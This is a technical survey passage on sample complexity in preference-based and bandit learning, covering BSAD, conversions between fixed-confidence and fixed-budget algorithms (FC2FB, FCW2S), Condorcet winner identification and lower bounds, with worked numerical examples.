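PEPS with a fixed number of episodes per state doesn't take advantage of easy choices. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, let the data determine when to move on. Their algorithm, *Batched Sequential Action Dueling* (BSAD), also works backwards through the steps:

1. Explore so as to visit all the states of the current step often, rather than aiming for one state at a time.
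2. In each state, compare a promising action with its strongest rival, as judged by confidence bounds.
3. Consider a state settled when the lower confidence bounds show that one action beats every other action at least half the time.
4. When every state of the step is settled, record the winning actions and move back one step.

BSAD needs δ but no ε or budget, and it looks for the exact optimal policy. Steps end quickly when people clearly prefer one option. With δ = 0.05 and the time-uniform interval used earlier for two options, identifying the preferred option takes about 34 comparisons if people choose it 90 percent of the time, compared with the earlier figure of about 30,400 if they choose it 52 percent of the time.

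But a single hard state can delay a whole step. Suppose three states are settled after a few dozen comparisons and the fourth has two nearly equal actions. The learner has to stay at that step until it can tell them apart, even if the best policy almost never visits that state. As printed, the algorithm also keeps requesting comparisons in the three settled states whenever it passes through them. If two actions are equally good, it may never finish, so Zhang and colleagues assume a unique best action in every state and suggest giving the algorithm a minimum gap where that assumption fails.

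Their bound on the number of episodes is, apart from logarithmic factors other than log(1/δ),

Σ S·A³·h²·M·log(1/δ) / min (Δ·p)²,

summed over the steps h. Here M is the number of trajectories on each side of a comparison, Δ is the gap in win probability between the best action and another, and p is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the state. The minimum covers all the states and inferior actions of the step.

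The bound is linear in S, while the bounds for PEPS contain higher powers of S. However, this bound can also grow with the number of states through p. If an episode is equally likely to reach each state of a step, p is 0.25 with four states and 0.025 with 40, so 1/p² grows a hundredfold. PEPS can ignore a state that is almost impossible to reach, because ε allows for the resulting loss. BSAD has no such tolerance and must find the best action in every state.

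### Comparing batches of trajectories

Zhang and colleagues use batches because, as described earlier, an option with rare large rewards can be better on average and still lose most comparisons. In their example, one action earns a reward of D with probability 1/D and slightly less than 1 otherwise, while the other always earns 1. For D = 10, the first action earns almost twice as much on average but loses most comparisons, so comparing more single trajectories would only make the learner more certain, wrongly, that the second action is better.

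The remedy is to show a person M trajectories from each action and ask which set is better on average. For small batches, the risky action wins if its set contains at least one large reward, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^M. This probability is 34 percent for four trajectories and 52 percent for seven. Seven is the smallest batch size for which the better action wins more than half the time, and each comparison then takes 14 episodes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, a batch size of order D²/Δ² is enough, where D is the largest possible reward and Δ is now the smallest difference in value between the best action and another.

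In simulations based on this example with D = 10, BSAD settled on an inferior policy with batches of two and four, as the calculation predicts. With larger batches it found the optimal policy. As the batches grew, the number of episodes it needed first fell, because the preferences became clearer, and then rose, because each comparison took more episodes. BSAD learned faster than a batched version of PEPS at every fixed exploration length Zhang and colleagues tried, and almost as fast as Q-learning, which has access to the rewards.

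This test was very small, with two steps and only a few states, in an environment designed to show why batches matter. The simulated judge always identified the batch with the higher average reward. A person reading 14 answers or watching 14 robot movements may well judge less reliably. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing batches shouldn't be much harder than comparing single trajectories if the batches aren't too large, but they didn't test this with people.

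### After BSAD

A separate dueling bandit for each state is feasible only if the learner can visit every state repeatedly, and a language model never sees most possible conversations. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, point out that the results for PEPS and BSAD hold only for finite sets of states and actions. Their alternative adjusts the parameters of a whole policy. The learner makes a small random change to the parameters, runs the old and new policies, and asks people which trajectories they prefer. It uses the answers to estimate how much the change improved the policy's value, then moves the parameters in a direction that should increase that value.

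The learner now divides its budget among T updates, N random changes per update and M human judgements for each pair of trajectories. The error bound has three terms, which shrink roughly as 1/T, 1/√N and 1/√M. Halving all three requires doubling T and quadrupling both N and M, which raises the total number of judgements about 32-fold. The bound guarantees convergence only to a stationary policy, one that small changes no longer improve to first order, so a much better policy may exist. The method also requires a known function that converts differences in reward into win probabilities. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) removes this requirement.

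Other researchers learn a model of the rewards from the comparisons. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the number of samples this takes, and *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) bounds the cumulative regret.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem for a fixed number of comparisons. Its algorithm, PSPL, starts with a set of existing comparisons and runs for K further rounds. In each round it draws two plausible models of the environment and its rewards, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and obtains a preference between the two trajectories. The states it visits depend on the two policies, and it doesn't assign each state a share of the budget. The policies become more alike as uncertainty decreases.

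For a fixed set of existing comparisons, the simple regret after K rounds is at most of order √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithmic factors. Agnihotri and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so a loss of ε on Xu and colleagues' scale corresponds to Hε here. Setting the bound equal to Hε and solving gives K = HS²A/ε², which is 600,000 in the example with 20 states, the same as for PEPS without a target.

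The new theorem requires stronger assumptions. The learner needs a prior distribution over environments, rewards must be linear in known features, and preferences must follow a logistic model. The theorem covers an ideal version that samples exactly from the updated distribution, while the experiments use an approximation. The approximate version had lower simple regret than DPS in two standard control problems, averaged over five runs.

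## Can an algorithm for one setting be turned into one for the other?

Most of the algorithms so far work in only one setting. TREEASCENT takes δ and determines when to stop, so someone with a budget of exactly 500 comparisons can't use it as it stands. Sequential Halving takes a budget, but its output doesn't show how reliable the answer is. A general conversion would save researchers from designing and analysing every method twice.

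Converting a fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one is easier than the reverse. Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) do this for a wide range of algorithms without changing their internals. In the other direction, the learner also needs a certificate, because a larger budget alone doesn't show that an answer is correct.

### If the cost were known

The conversion starts from a fixed-confidence algorithm with two guarantees. For every δ, the probability that it stops and returns a wrong arm is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it also stops within

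A·ln(1/δ) + C

samples, where A and C depend on the instance but not on δ. Successive elimination meets both conditions, with A of the order of Σ 1/Δ² apart from logarithmic factors, even though some of its runs never stop.

A user who knew A and C could pick the δ at which this cost equals the budget of N samples:

δ = exp(−(N − C)/A)

The learner runs the algorithm at that δ and returns its answer, or any arm if the algorithm hasn't stopped when the budget runs out. The learner can fail because the algorithm stops with a wrong arm or doesn't stop in time. Each has probability at most δ, so the probability of error is at most 2δ. With A = 20, C = 0 and N = 1,024, δ is e^−51.2, so the risk of error is negligible.

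Some algorithms with a preset accuracy can be converted to a fixed budget by setting their number of comparisons equal to the budget and solving for δ, the allowed probability of failure. This works because the formula for the number of comparisons doesn't depend on the gaps between arms. For example, SEQ-ELIMINATE with 16 arms and ε = 0.2 makes 750·ln(32/δ) comparisons, so a budget of 6,000 gives a δ of about 0.011.

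The user of an algorithm that adapts to the gaps would have to guess A. Suppose the true value is 20. A guess of 10 gives a target of e^−102.4, which can take 2,048 samples, so the budget may well run out before there is an answer. A guess of 40 gives a target of e^−25.6, which takes about 512 samples and leaves half the budget unused. Guessing too high is safer because it only weakens a guarantee that was stronger than anyone needs.

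### Strict targets first

Balagopalan and colleagues' method, FC2FB (fixed confidence to fixed budget), in effect tries successively higher guesses. The user chooses a mild failure target δ₀, such as 1/e, and a number Q, at most N/2, that controls the number of stages.

1. Set the number of stages to R = ⌊log₂(N/Q)⌋, and give each stage an equal share of the budget.
2. In stage r, start the fixed-confidence algorithm afresh with failure target δ₀^(2^(R − r)).
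3. If the algorithm hasn't stopped when the stage's share is gone, cut it off and move to the next stage.
4. Return the answer of the first stage that stops by itself. If none does, return any arm.

Each target is the square root of the one before, so the targets start extremely strict and loosen quickly. With N = 1,024, Q = 16, δ₀ = 1/e, A = 20 and C = 0, there are six stages of 170 samples.

| Stage | Failure target | Samples needed at A = 20 | Largest A that fits into 170 samples |
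|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e⁻³² | 640 | 5.3 |
| 2 | e⁻¹⁶ | 320 | 10.6 |
| 3 | e⁻⁸ | 160 | 21.3 |
| 4 | e⁻⁴ | 80 | 42.5 |
| 5 | e⁻² | 40 | 85 |
| 6 | e⁻¹ | 20 | 170 |

The first two stages will probably hit their limit. The third has enough samples and stops with probability at least 1 − e⁻⁸. The learner never uses A.

If the learner starts with the strictest target and works toward looser ones, its first answer usually comes from the strictest target the budget can support. If it started with e⁻¹ instead, that run would stop within about 20 samples, and the learner would accept an answer with up to a 37 percent chance of being wrong.

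The same reasoning bounds the probability of error. The last three stages matter only if the third fails to stop, which happens with probability at most e⁻⁸. The probability that one of the first three stages stops with a wrong arm is at most e⁻³² + e⁻¹⁶ + e⁻⁸. The total probability of error is therefore at most about 2e⁻⁸, or 0.07 percent.

A user who knew A could get the same guarantee from 160 samples instead of 1,024. Most of the difference comes from splitting the budget six ways. A little comes from the fixed set of targets, since 170 samples would be enough for a target of e^−8.5.

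FC2FB limits each stage so that a run that never stops uses up only its own share of the budget. In 2016 Jun and Nowak proposed a conversion for one algorithm, LUCB, that worked in the opposite order, waiting for LUCB to stop and then restarting it with a smaller δ. Balagopalan and colleagues believe the proof contains an error that can't be repaired, because one version of LUCB has a constant probability of never stopping, and the learner would then wait forever.

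### The logarithmic price

The general theorem says that, once the budget is large enough,

P(error) ≤ 3·exp( −N / (4Q/ln(1/δ₀) + 4A·log₂(N/Q)) )

"Large enough" means N ≥ 2G·ln(2G/Q), where G = A·ln(1/δ₀) + C + 1. In the example, this is only about 41 samples. The proof also assumes that A·ln(1/δ₀) ≥ C + 1, which the theorem doesn't state. A user can always meet this condition by using a larger A in the formula, but that weakens the bound.

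If A were known, the error would fall like exp(−N/A). The theorem has 4A·log₂(N/Q) in place of A. The logarithm is roughly the number of stages, which grows slowly, from 6 at 1,024 samples to 15 at a million. Balagopalan and colleagues are referring to this logarithm when they call fixed budget no harder than fixed confidence "up to logarithmic factors".

For a moderate budget, these factors are large. In the example, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 46 percent, whereas the direct calculation gave 0.07 percent. The theorem requires about 6,350 samples to guarantee the error that the direct calculation gives at 1,024.

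A base algorithm with wide confidence intervals further increases the number of draws needed. For the earlier example of four arms with means 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, successive elimination needs about 10,600 draws to stop at an error target of e⁻⁴, by the method used for the earlier table of draws. With Q = 4 there are 15 stages, so a stage gets that many draws only when the whole budget is about 159,000. The converted algorithm then has a guaranteed error of at most about 4 percent. Successive Rejects has a proven bound of 5 percent on the same arms after 1,520 draws. There is therefore no practical reason to convert successive elimination for ordinary arms with numerical rewards.

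Q also has to be chosen carefully. In the example with 1,024 samples, Q = 1 would create ten stages of 102 samples, and the strictest target that fits is e⁻⁴. Q = 128 would create only three stages, each with plenty of samples, but the first stage's target would be no stricter than e⁻⁴. Either choice raises the error bound from 0.07 percent to 3.7 percent. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend Q = 1 in general, Q = K in practice for K unrelated arms, and Q = 2K·ln K where they describe the algorithm.

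If the budget is unknown, the learner can restart FC2FB repeatedly, doubling the budget each time, as is done with Sequential Halving. The error bound of this anytime version has the same form, with an exponent about a quarter as large.

### Voting when the guarantee is weaker

Many fixed-confidence algorithms lack the guarantee that FC2FB needs. Their proofs may cover only one value of δ, or bound only the average number of samples. By Markov's inequality, a run takes more than 1/δ times the average with probability at most δ. But this limit grows with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ), and at δ = 10⁻⁶ it is a million times the average.

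Balagopalan and colleagues repair this with a vote, in a method called FCW2S (fixed confidence, weak to strong). It resembles BrakeBooster, described earlier, but lets the copies run side by side without a cap:

1. Start L independent copies of the weak algorithm, all with the same mild failure target δ₀ < 1/(4e), which is about 0.09.
2. Give the copies samples in turn, and record the answer of each one that stops.
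3. When half the copies have stopped, end the run and return the arm with the most votes.

For the result to be wrong, at least a quarter of all the copies must have stopped with a wrong arm, because half of them vote and at least half of those votes must be wrong. For the run to be slow, half the copies must be slow. Both become exponentially unlikely as L grows, and

L = 4·ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(4eδ₀))

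copies are enough to keep each probability below δ. If one copy stops within f samples with probability at least 1 − δ₀, the whole run stops within L·f samples with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this takes 13 copies.

Suppose the weak algorithm has only a bound on its average, and δ₀ = 1/(8e) (about 0.046). Markov's inequality then gives each copy a limit of about 22 times the average. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the total for 80 copies is about 1,740 times the average, instead of a million times. At δ = 0.001, the total is 870 times the average instead of 1,000, so the vote hardly helps at the failure probabilities that preference studies would use.

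The proofs of both methods use only the probabilities of stopping late and of stopping with a wrong answer, so they hold whether a sample is a numerical reward or a comparison between two options. Applying FCW2S and then FC2FB could therefore turn TREEASCENT, which has a proven bound on its average number of comparisons, into a fixed-budget learner for Condorcet winners. However, the constants would multiply, so this combination is more useful in a proof than in a study with a few hundred comparisons.

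The theory behind FC2FB does not cover Track-and-Stop, whose guarantee on the number of samples holds only in the limit as δ goes to 0. A learner can still run Track-and-Stop inside FC2FB, but Balagopalan and colleagues give no error bound for the result.

### Where the conversion helps

Converting a fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one is useful for problems where the known fixed-confidence bounds are better. One example is the *unimodal bandit*, where the arms have a known order and their means rise to a single peak and then fall. The earlier fixed-budget bound that Balagopalan and colleagues cite grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference between neighbours. For five arms with means 0, 0.01, 0.51, 0.01 and 0, this is 10,000. The fixed-confidence bound depends on the distances from the best arm. If Δ is instead each arm's distance from the best, the sum of 1/Δ² over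 the four inferior arms is about 16. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. FC2FB, with FCW2S as an intermediate step, extends the better bound to fixed budgets.

Another example is a set of arms with known but different amounts of noise. The learner should draw noisier arms more often, but only as much as their gaps require. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated 32 arms with normally distributed noise. The runner-up was 0.1 worse than the best arm, the other thirty were 0.8 worse, and the variances lay between 1 and 2. They converted an elimination algorithm that accounts for each arm's noise, and compared it with Sequential Halving and with SHVar, a version of Sequential Halving that draws noisier arms more often.

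Ignoring constants and logarithms, the conversion, FC2FB, has the lowest bound. If every variance is 1.5, the bounds are about 370 for FC2FB, 590 for Sequential Halving and 4,800 for SHVar, whose bound uses the smallest gap for every arm. Over 5,000 runs, FC2FB made fewer errors than both rivals at every budget tested except 1,000, where it made more. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the logarithm in the theorem still matters at that budget. When the number of arms rose from 32 to 128 with the budget held at 6,000, FC2FB continued to do well, but SHVar did well only with few arms.

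Balagopalan and colleagues also built an instance to defeat SHVar. It has 31 good arms with very little noise and one bad arm with a lot. With a budget of 6,000, SHVar has 1,200 draws for its first round and spends 1,169 of them on the bad arm, which leaves one for each good arm. It then drops half the arms, often including the best. FC2FB made no errors, but neither did ordinary Sequential Halving. SHVar's error didn't fall with larger budgets, partly because the researchers adjusted the noise and the gaps to each budget to keep the instance hard for SHVar.

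The algorithm as printed can't have produced the results of the first experiment. Its elimination step needs about 2,000 draws to finish the first phase with 32 arms, even at a target of e⁻¹, and several thousand draws per arm to resolve a gap of 0.1. With 6,000 draws in total, practically every stage would reach its limit, and the learner would return an arbitrary arm. The simulations presumably used smaller constants or a better fallback, such as the arm with the highest average. Changing the fallback wouldn't affect the theorem, because the proof already counts every run without an answer as an error.

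Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less practical for small problems, because stages don't share samples. In the example with A = 20, the learner discards 340 samples before the third stage and, if that stage stops, leaves at least 514 others in the budget unused. Their theory also assumes a unique best arm. They leave open whether a similar conversion exists for simple regret, or for an algorithm that accepts any arm within ε of the best. This restriction matters for preferences because two of the options people compare may be almost equally good.

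### Why doubling the budget is not enough

Suppose the learner has a good fixed-budget algorithm and the user wants an error probability of at most a stated δ. The learner could run the algorithm with larger and larger budgets. The error probability would fall with each run, but, as explained earlier, the learner can't determine how low it is.

Stopping when two runs agree is also unsafe. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by a gap of 0.02. The learner takes a majority of 150 comparisons, then a majority of 300 new ones, and stops if the two agree. The majorities are wrong 31 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Both are wrong in about 8 percent of studies, which is already more than a δ of 0.05 allows. As the gap approaches zero, the majorities agree only by chance, and about half of the answers the learner accepts are wrong.

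The learner therefore needs a test that rarely accepts a wrong answer, whatever the gaps are. For numerical rewards, FC-DSH runs Sequential Halving repeatedly, doubling the budget each time, and checks confidence intervals after each run. There are more ways to build such a test when the goal is to find a Condorcet winner, because comparisons between two losing arms can also be informative.

### A budgeted run with a pass or fail flag

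Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume only that a Condorcet winner exists. Their budgeted algorithm, FB-CWI, returns a candidate together with a flag that says whether the run passed its test. It divides its comparisons among rounds of elimination, and in each round it does the following for every surviving arm:

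1. Spend a quarter of the arm's share looking for a strong opponent, one that beats it by a wide margin. The search covers all K arms, including those already dropped, and uses Bracketed Sequential Halving.
2. Spend another quarter on fresh comparisons with that opponent, to estimate the margin.
3. Spend the remaining half on comparisons with other survivors, to estimate how the arm does against its tougher rivals. The estimate aims for a value between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter of its gaps.
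4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3 to get a score, counting step 2 only if it is negative.

The learner then drops the lowest-scoring eighth of the arms. The Condorcet winner beats every other arm, so its score is negative only by chance. Step 3 handles the case where the winner barely beats one rival. Step 2 would then give the winner a result near zero, like that of many weaker arms, even though most of the winner's other gaps may be large.

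A run passes if the best score among the dropped arms was clearly negative in every round, which makes it unlikely that the winner was among them. It also passes if the remaining candidate succeeds in a direct test against all its rivals at the end. Otherwise, the fixed-confidence algorithm, FC-CWI, doubles the budget and starts again. It returns the candidate from the first run that passes. The score threshold becomes stricter with each doubling to account for the repeated checks, much like the shares δ/(n(n + 1)) in the earlier time-uniform bound.

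As before, doubling adds only a constant factor. If a run is sure to pass once its budget scale reaches T, the learner makes fewer than 8T total comparisons. But the smallest usable scale is large. With 64 arms, FB-CWI does not certify anything below about 16,000.

The test on scores depends more on the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists than the direct test does. The direct test checks that the candidate beats every rival. The test on scores shows only that the dropped arms are not Condorcet winners, so the last arm is guaranteed to be the winner only if one exists. If preferences form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner, the test on scores can pass even though the returned arm loses to another arm. A user who isn't sure that a winner exists should therefore rely only on the direct test.

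### Searching and certifying

Saad and colleagues separate the cost of finding an informative comparison from the cost of certifying it. Suppose that arm i loses to s of the K arms by a gap of at least Δ. A random opponent is one of these with probability s/K, so the learner has to try about K/s opponents, with about 1/Δ² comparisons each. After that, certifying that arm i really loses to the chosen opponent takes log(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons. Summed over all the losing arms and apart from logarithmic factors, this gives

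search: Σ K/(sΔ²) + log(1/δ) · max K/(sΔ²)

certification: log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δ²

where s and Δ can differ from arm to arm. In the search, log(1/δ) multiplies only the term for the hardest arm. The direct route, which shows that the winner beats each rival, costs log(1/δ)·Σ 1/Δ² with the winner's own gaps.

In an example with 100 arms and δ = 0.05, the Condorcet winner beats each of the other 99 arms by only 0.02, but each of those 99 loses to ten of the others by 0.3.

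| What the learner establishes | Comparisons, without constants and logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| The winner beats all 99 rivals | 741,000 |
| Each of the 99 loses to somebody: search | 11,300 |
| Each of the 99 loses to somebody: certification | 3,300 |

Ruling out the losers takes about 50 times fewer comparisons here, and most of the comparisons go into the search. If each arm had only one opponent that beat it by 0.3, the search would take about 113,000 comparisons, while certification would take the same number as before. Saad and colleagues prove that FC-CWI achieves the best trade-off, apart from logarithmic factors, without being given s, and that no method can do much better on every arrangement of the same gaps.

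The new method helps when the Condorcet winner beats the other arms only narrowly, but each of those arms loses clearly to another. It has no advantage under strong stochastic transitivity, because the Condorcet winner is then every other arm's strongest opponent. In that case, the direct route is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

In simulations with δ = 0.1, Saad and colleagues gave each losing arm nonzero gaps with 30 percent of the others and left the remaining pairs tied. With 64 arms, FC-CWI needed fewer comparisons than MidSearch, a 2024 method that relies on the winner's own gaps, at every gap size tested. Explore–Verify, which Karnin published in 2016, became competitive when the gaps among losing arms were large. With 100 to 900 arms, the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster than the number FC-CWI needed.

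These simulations don't test the guarantee itself, because Saad and colleagues multiplied each method's thresholds by a fixed factor to make up for conservative constants. The theorem also requires a constant in the stopping rule to be at least some value c₀, which they don't compute. Until someone does, a user can't set the flag so that it provably meets a given δ.

### The average hides the search

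Explore–Verify's bound is on the average number of comparisons, whereas Saad and colleagues bound the number that suffices in all but a fraction δ of runs. They prove that these two numbers can differ by a factor of up to about K, so the bounds are not directly comparable. For very small δ, Explore–Verify appears to need fewer comparisons than FC-CWI because log(1/δ) in its bound multiplies only the number of comparisons needed for certification, where each arm is compared with its strongest opponent.

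Suppose 98 of 99 losing arms each lose to thirty others by 0.25. The last loses to a single opponent by 0.02, and the Condorcet winner beats everyone by 0.01. For very small δ, the average number of comparisons is then about 4,100·log(1/δ), while the number that is enough for all but a fraction δ of runs is about 254,000·log(1/δ), or 62 times as many. The difference comes from searching for that single opponent among 99 candidates. A learner judged on its average can use a moderately reliable search and start again in the rare runs where it fails. If the learner must finish on time in nearly every run, the search has to be as reliable as the final answer.

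A fixed-budget learner can't exceed its budget to recover from a failed search, so FC2FB requires a limit on the running time that holds with high probability, and an algorithm with a limit only on its average running time must first go through the voting step.

Saad and colleagues give FB-CWI two error bounds for use with a fixed budget of N, where the learner ignores the flag and returns the candidate. With H = Σ 1/Δ² for the winner's own gaps, the first bound falls like

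exp(−c·N / (log N · log K · H)),

where c is a constant. The second uses the gaps among losing arms and falls like

exp(−c₁·(N − c₂·S·log⁶S) / (log⁴K · log N · (M + V)))

Here S = Σ K/(sΔ²) measures the total comparisons needed for the search, M is its largest single term, and V = Σ 1/Δ² measures the comparisons needed for certification, without log(1/δ). The second bound is uninformative until the learner has made enough comparisons for the search, and after that it falls quickly. In the example with 100 arms, each with ten strong opponents, M + V is about 1,200 and H is about 247,500.

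The factor log⁶S makes this comparison unreliable at realistic sizes. With S = 11,000 it is about 650,000, so the second bound, taken literally, applies only after about 7 billion comparisons, times an unknown constant. The bound for FC-CWI also omits this factor, among others. The 50-fold reduction in the table therefore describes how the required number of comparisons scales, and the proof doesn't guarantee it with only 15,000 comparisons.

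### One sampling rule for both settings

A different approach is to build one algorithm for both settings. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric did this in 2012 with UGapE, which uses the same rules to choose and return arms in both. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, only one parameter in the confidence regions differs between the settings.

For a fixed budget, the right value of that parameter depends on

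Hε = Σ 1/max(Δ, ε)²,

summed over the arms other than the best. As with H₂(ε), the accuracy limits the effect of near-ties, but the learner would still need to know the other gaps, just as it does for UCB-E.

UGapE is a template for two related algorithms. A proof about one of them doesn't guarantee anything about another method, so Balagopalan and colleagues don't regard UGapE as a conversion. FC2FB works with any algorithm that meets its conditions and doesn't need an estimate of the hardness H, but UCB-E has the tighter bound when H is known.

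UGapE also did poorly in a fixed-budget test in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023). The best arm had a mean of 0.5 and all the others 0.45. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Arms and draws | UGapE | Sequential Halving | Successive Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, 6,400 draws | 34.7 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 arms, 8,000 draws | 32.2 | 14.5 | 4.3 |
| 20 arms, 12,000 draws | 42.8 | 25.2 | 9.4 |
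| 20 arms, 16,000 draws | 38.6 | 17.9 | 4.4 |

With 10 arms, 25% more draws nearly halved the error of Successive Rejects but barely changed that of UGapE. All the inferior arms in this test are equally bad, so it provides little evidence about instances where a few arms are close to the best and many are much worse, which is where adapting to the gaps should help most.

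## Is either setting harder than the other?

FC2FB shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a fixed budget is no harder than fixed confidence. Such factors can easily multiply the number of draws by ten, so researchers have also compared the settings by the exact rate at which the error probability falls. By that measure, which setting is harder depends on the problem.

### Two arms with normal noise

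Kaufmann and colleagues compare the settings by how many extra draws the best possible learner needs to divide a small error probability by e (about 2.7). For fixed confidence, this number is κ_C, the limit of E[τ]/ln(1/δ) as δ goes to 0. For a fixed budget, it is κ_B, the limit of N/ln(1/P(error)) as N grows.

For two arms with a gap Δ and normal noise with known standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the settings are equally hard:

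κ_C = κ_B = 2(σ₁ + σ₂)²/Δ²

In both settings, the best learner draws each arm in proportion to its standard deviation. It can do this from the start because these proportions don't depend on the unknown means.

Classical statistics suggests that a sequential test needs fewer draws on average than a fixed-size test when the learner knows the two means but not which arm has which. If both arms have standard deviation σ, a test with a sample size fixed in advance needs about 8σ²/Δ² · ln(1/δ) draws, while Wald's 1945 sequential test averages a quarter of that. Wald's test only has to rule out the alternative in which the means are swapped. A learner that doesn't know the means must also rule out alternatives in which both means lie close to the midpoint. Each arm's mean is then only half as far from its true value as in the swap, so each draw provides a quarter as much evidence and the advantage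 disappears.

The equality holds only in the limit as the error probability goes to zero. With σ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, κ is 200 in both settings. An even split errs 5 percent of the time after 271 draws, whereas the lower bound behind Track-and-Stop requires an average of at least 530 draws at δ = 0.05. For an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the numbers are about 4,050 and 4,600. The fixed-confidence setting requires more draws because its guarantee must hold for every gap.

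The stopping test can add many more draws. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated two arms with a gap of 0.01, running each setting of their algorithms a million times. A traditional threshold of ln(t/δ) took about three times as many draws as less cautious thresholds with a comparable error rate. A threshold of ln(1/δ), which doesn't account for repeated checks, could push the error rate above δ.

### Yes-or-no rewards

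For two arms with yes-or-no rewards, Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the fixed-confidence complexity κ_C is always larger than the fixed-budget complexity κ_B. The Kullback–Leibler divergence d(p, q) is the average evidence that a draw from an arm with mean p gives against the mean q. The two complexities differ because this divergence changes when p and q are swapped.

A fixed-confidence learner has to collect data from the true arms until they rule out every alternative, so its cost depends on d(truth, alternative). A fixed-budget learner makes an error when the true arms happen to produce data typical of an alternative. The probability of that after n draws falls roughly like exp(−n·d(alternative, truth)). With m for a mean at which the two arms would be level, the two measures are

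1/κ_C = min over m of max( d(μ₁, m), d(μ₂, m) )

1/κ_B = min over m of max( d(m, μ₁), d(m, μ₂) )

With normal noise of known variance, d(p, q) equals d(q, p), so the difference vanishes.

An extreme case shows why the order matters. If one arm always succeeds and the other always fails, a learner with a budget of two draws, one per arm, always identifies the better arm. A fixed-confidence learner that sees one success and one failure can't stop yet, because two arms with means near one half produce the same result about a quarter of the time.

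The table gives both measures for less extreme arms.

| Means | κ_C | κ_B | Extra draws for fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 100.1 | 98.8 | 1% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.72 | 1.96 | 39% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 153% |

Fixed confidence needs far more draws than fixed budget only when the problem is easy enough to solve with a handful. When the arms are hard to tell apart, the two settings need almost the same number.

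To reach κ_B exactly, a fixed-budget learner must divide its draws between the arms in the right proportion, which depends on the means when rewards are yes-or-no. For means of 0.2 and 0.1, it should give the better arm about 52 percent of the draws. A learner can split its draws evenly without knowing the means, and its error rate then falls only 0.2 percent more slowly.

### Many arms and an unknown hardness

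With more arms, a fixed budget can be the harder setting. A fixed-confidence learner needs on the order of H·log(1/δ) draws for small δ, even if it doesn't know H. Many researchers therefore expected some fixed-budget learner to achieve an error of about exp(−N/H) on every instance. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, by Carpentier and Locatelli, disproves this. For any strategy and a large enough budget, there is an instance with

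P(error) ≥ (1/6) · exp(−400·N/(log K · H)),

where H now leaves out the best arm's own term. The learner has lost a factor of order log K in the exponent.

The proof compares K instances:

1. In the baseline, arm 1 has a mean of 1/2, and every other arm k has a mean of 1/2 − dₖ.
2. Instance i raises the mean of arm i to 1/2 + dᵢ and leaves the others alone. Arm i is now the best, and the hardness is H(i).
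3. Suppose the learner would draw arm i about t times in the baseline. In instance i, arm i can produce the same misleading results by chance, with probability of roughly exp(−8dᵢ²t). The learner then returns arm 1.
4. To keep the error in each instance down to exp(−cN/H(i)), the learner therefore needs about cN/(8dᵢ²H(i)) draws of each arm i in the baseline. Together these draws can't exceed N.

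Step 4 limits c to about 8/h\*, where h\* is the sum of 1/(dᵢ²H(i)) over the raised arms. Carpentier and Locatelli choose dₖ = k/(4K), which makes h\* grow at least as fast as 0.3·log K. By direct calculation, h\* is 2.0 for four arms and about 5.4 for 100, so the limit on c falls from 4 to about 1.5.

A fixed-budget learner can't tell in time which instance it faces. If misleading draws make instance i look like the baseline, the learner spreads its budget over many arms and leaves too few draws of arm i to correct the error. A fixed-confidence learner that gets the same misleading draws can continue until it has enough data on every arm. Such runs are long but rare, so they hardly affect its average number of draws.

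The bound holds even if the learner knows all K instances completely and only has to identify the real one. The loss comes from having to adapt to an unknown hardness H, and UCB-E avoids it if the learner has a good upper bound on H. Successive Rejects loses only about this much, so its guarantee is the best possible up to constants.

Because of the constant of 400, the theorem rules out an error of exp(−N/H) only when log K is above 400, which means far more arms than any real study has. It does show that no constant c makes exp(−cN/H) achievable for every K. The construction also doesn't force a loss in every case. If the dₖ are proportional to (k/K)^α with α below 1/2, all K instances are about equally hard and h\* stays bounded as K grows. Carpentier and Locatelli leave open whether some algorithm can avoid the loss on such instances.

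### A benchmark that knows the means

H describes the difficulty of an instance only up to a constant factor. A sharper benchmark is the *static oracle*, which knows all the means and chooses the best fixed division of the budget. If it gives arm a the share wₐ of the draws and returns the arm with the highest average, its error falls like exp(−N·Γ), where

Γ = min over λ of Σ wₐ · d(λₐ, μₐ)

and λ again runs over the sets of means that make a different arm best. The oracle picks the shares that make Γ as large as possible. This is the formula for 1/T\* from the fixed-confidence setting with the two arguments of d exchanged. Under normal noise with known variances, the two are identical.

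Nobody can run the static oracle without knowing the means, and anyone who knew them would already know the best arm. But Track-and-Stop reaches the corresponding fixed-confidence benchmark on every instance without knowing the means. Qin asked in 2022 whether fixed-budget learning also has a *complexity*, meaning a function that limits the rate of every algorithm in some reasonable class and that a single algorithm in the class attains on every instance. Qin discusses two conjectures that earlier work had already refuted with counterexamples that have many yes-or-no arms. One is that the fixed-budget complexity equals the fixed-confidence complexity, and the other is that it equals the static oracle's.

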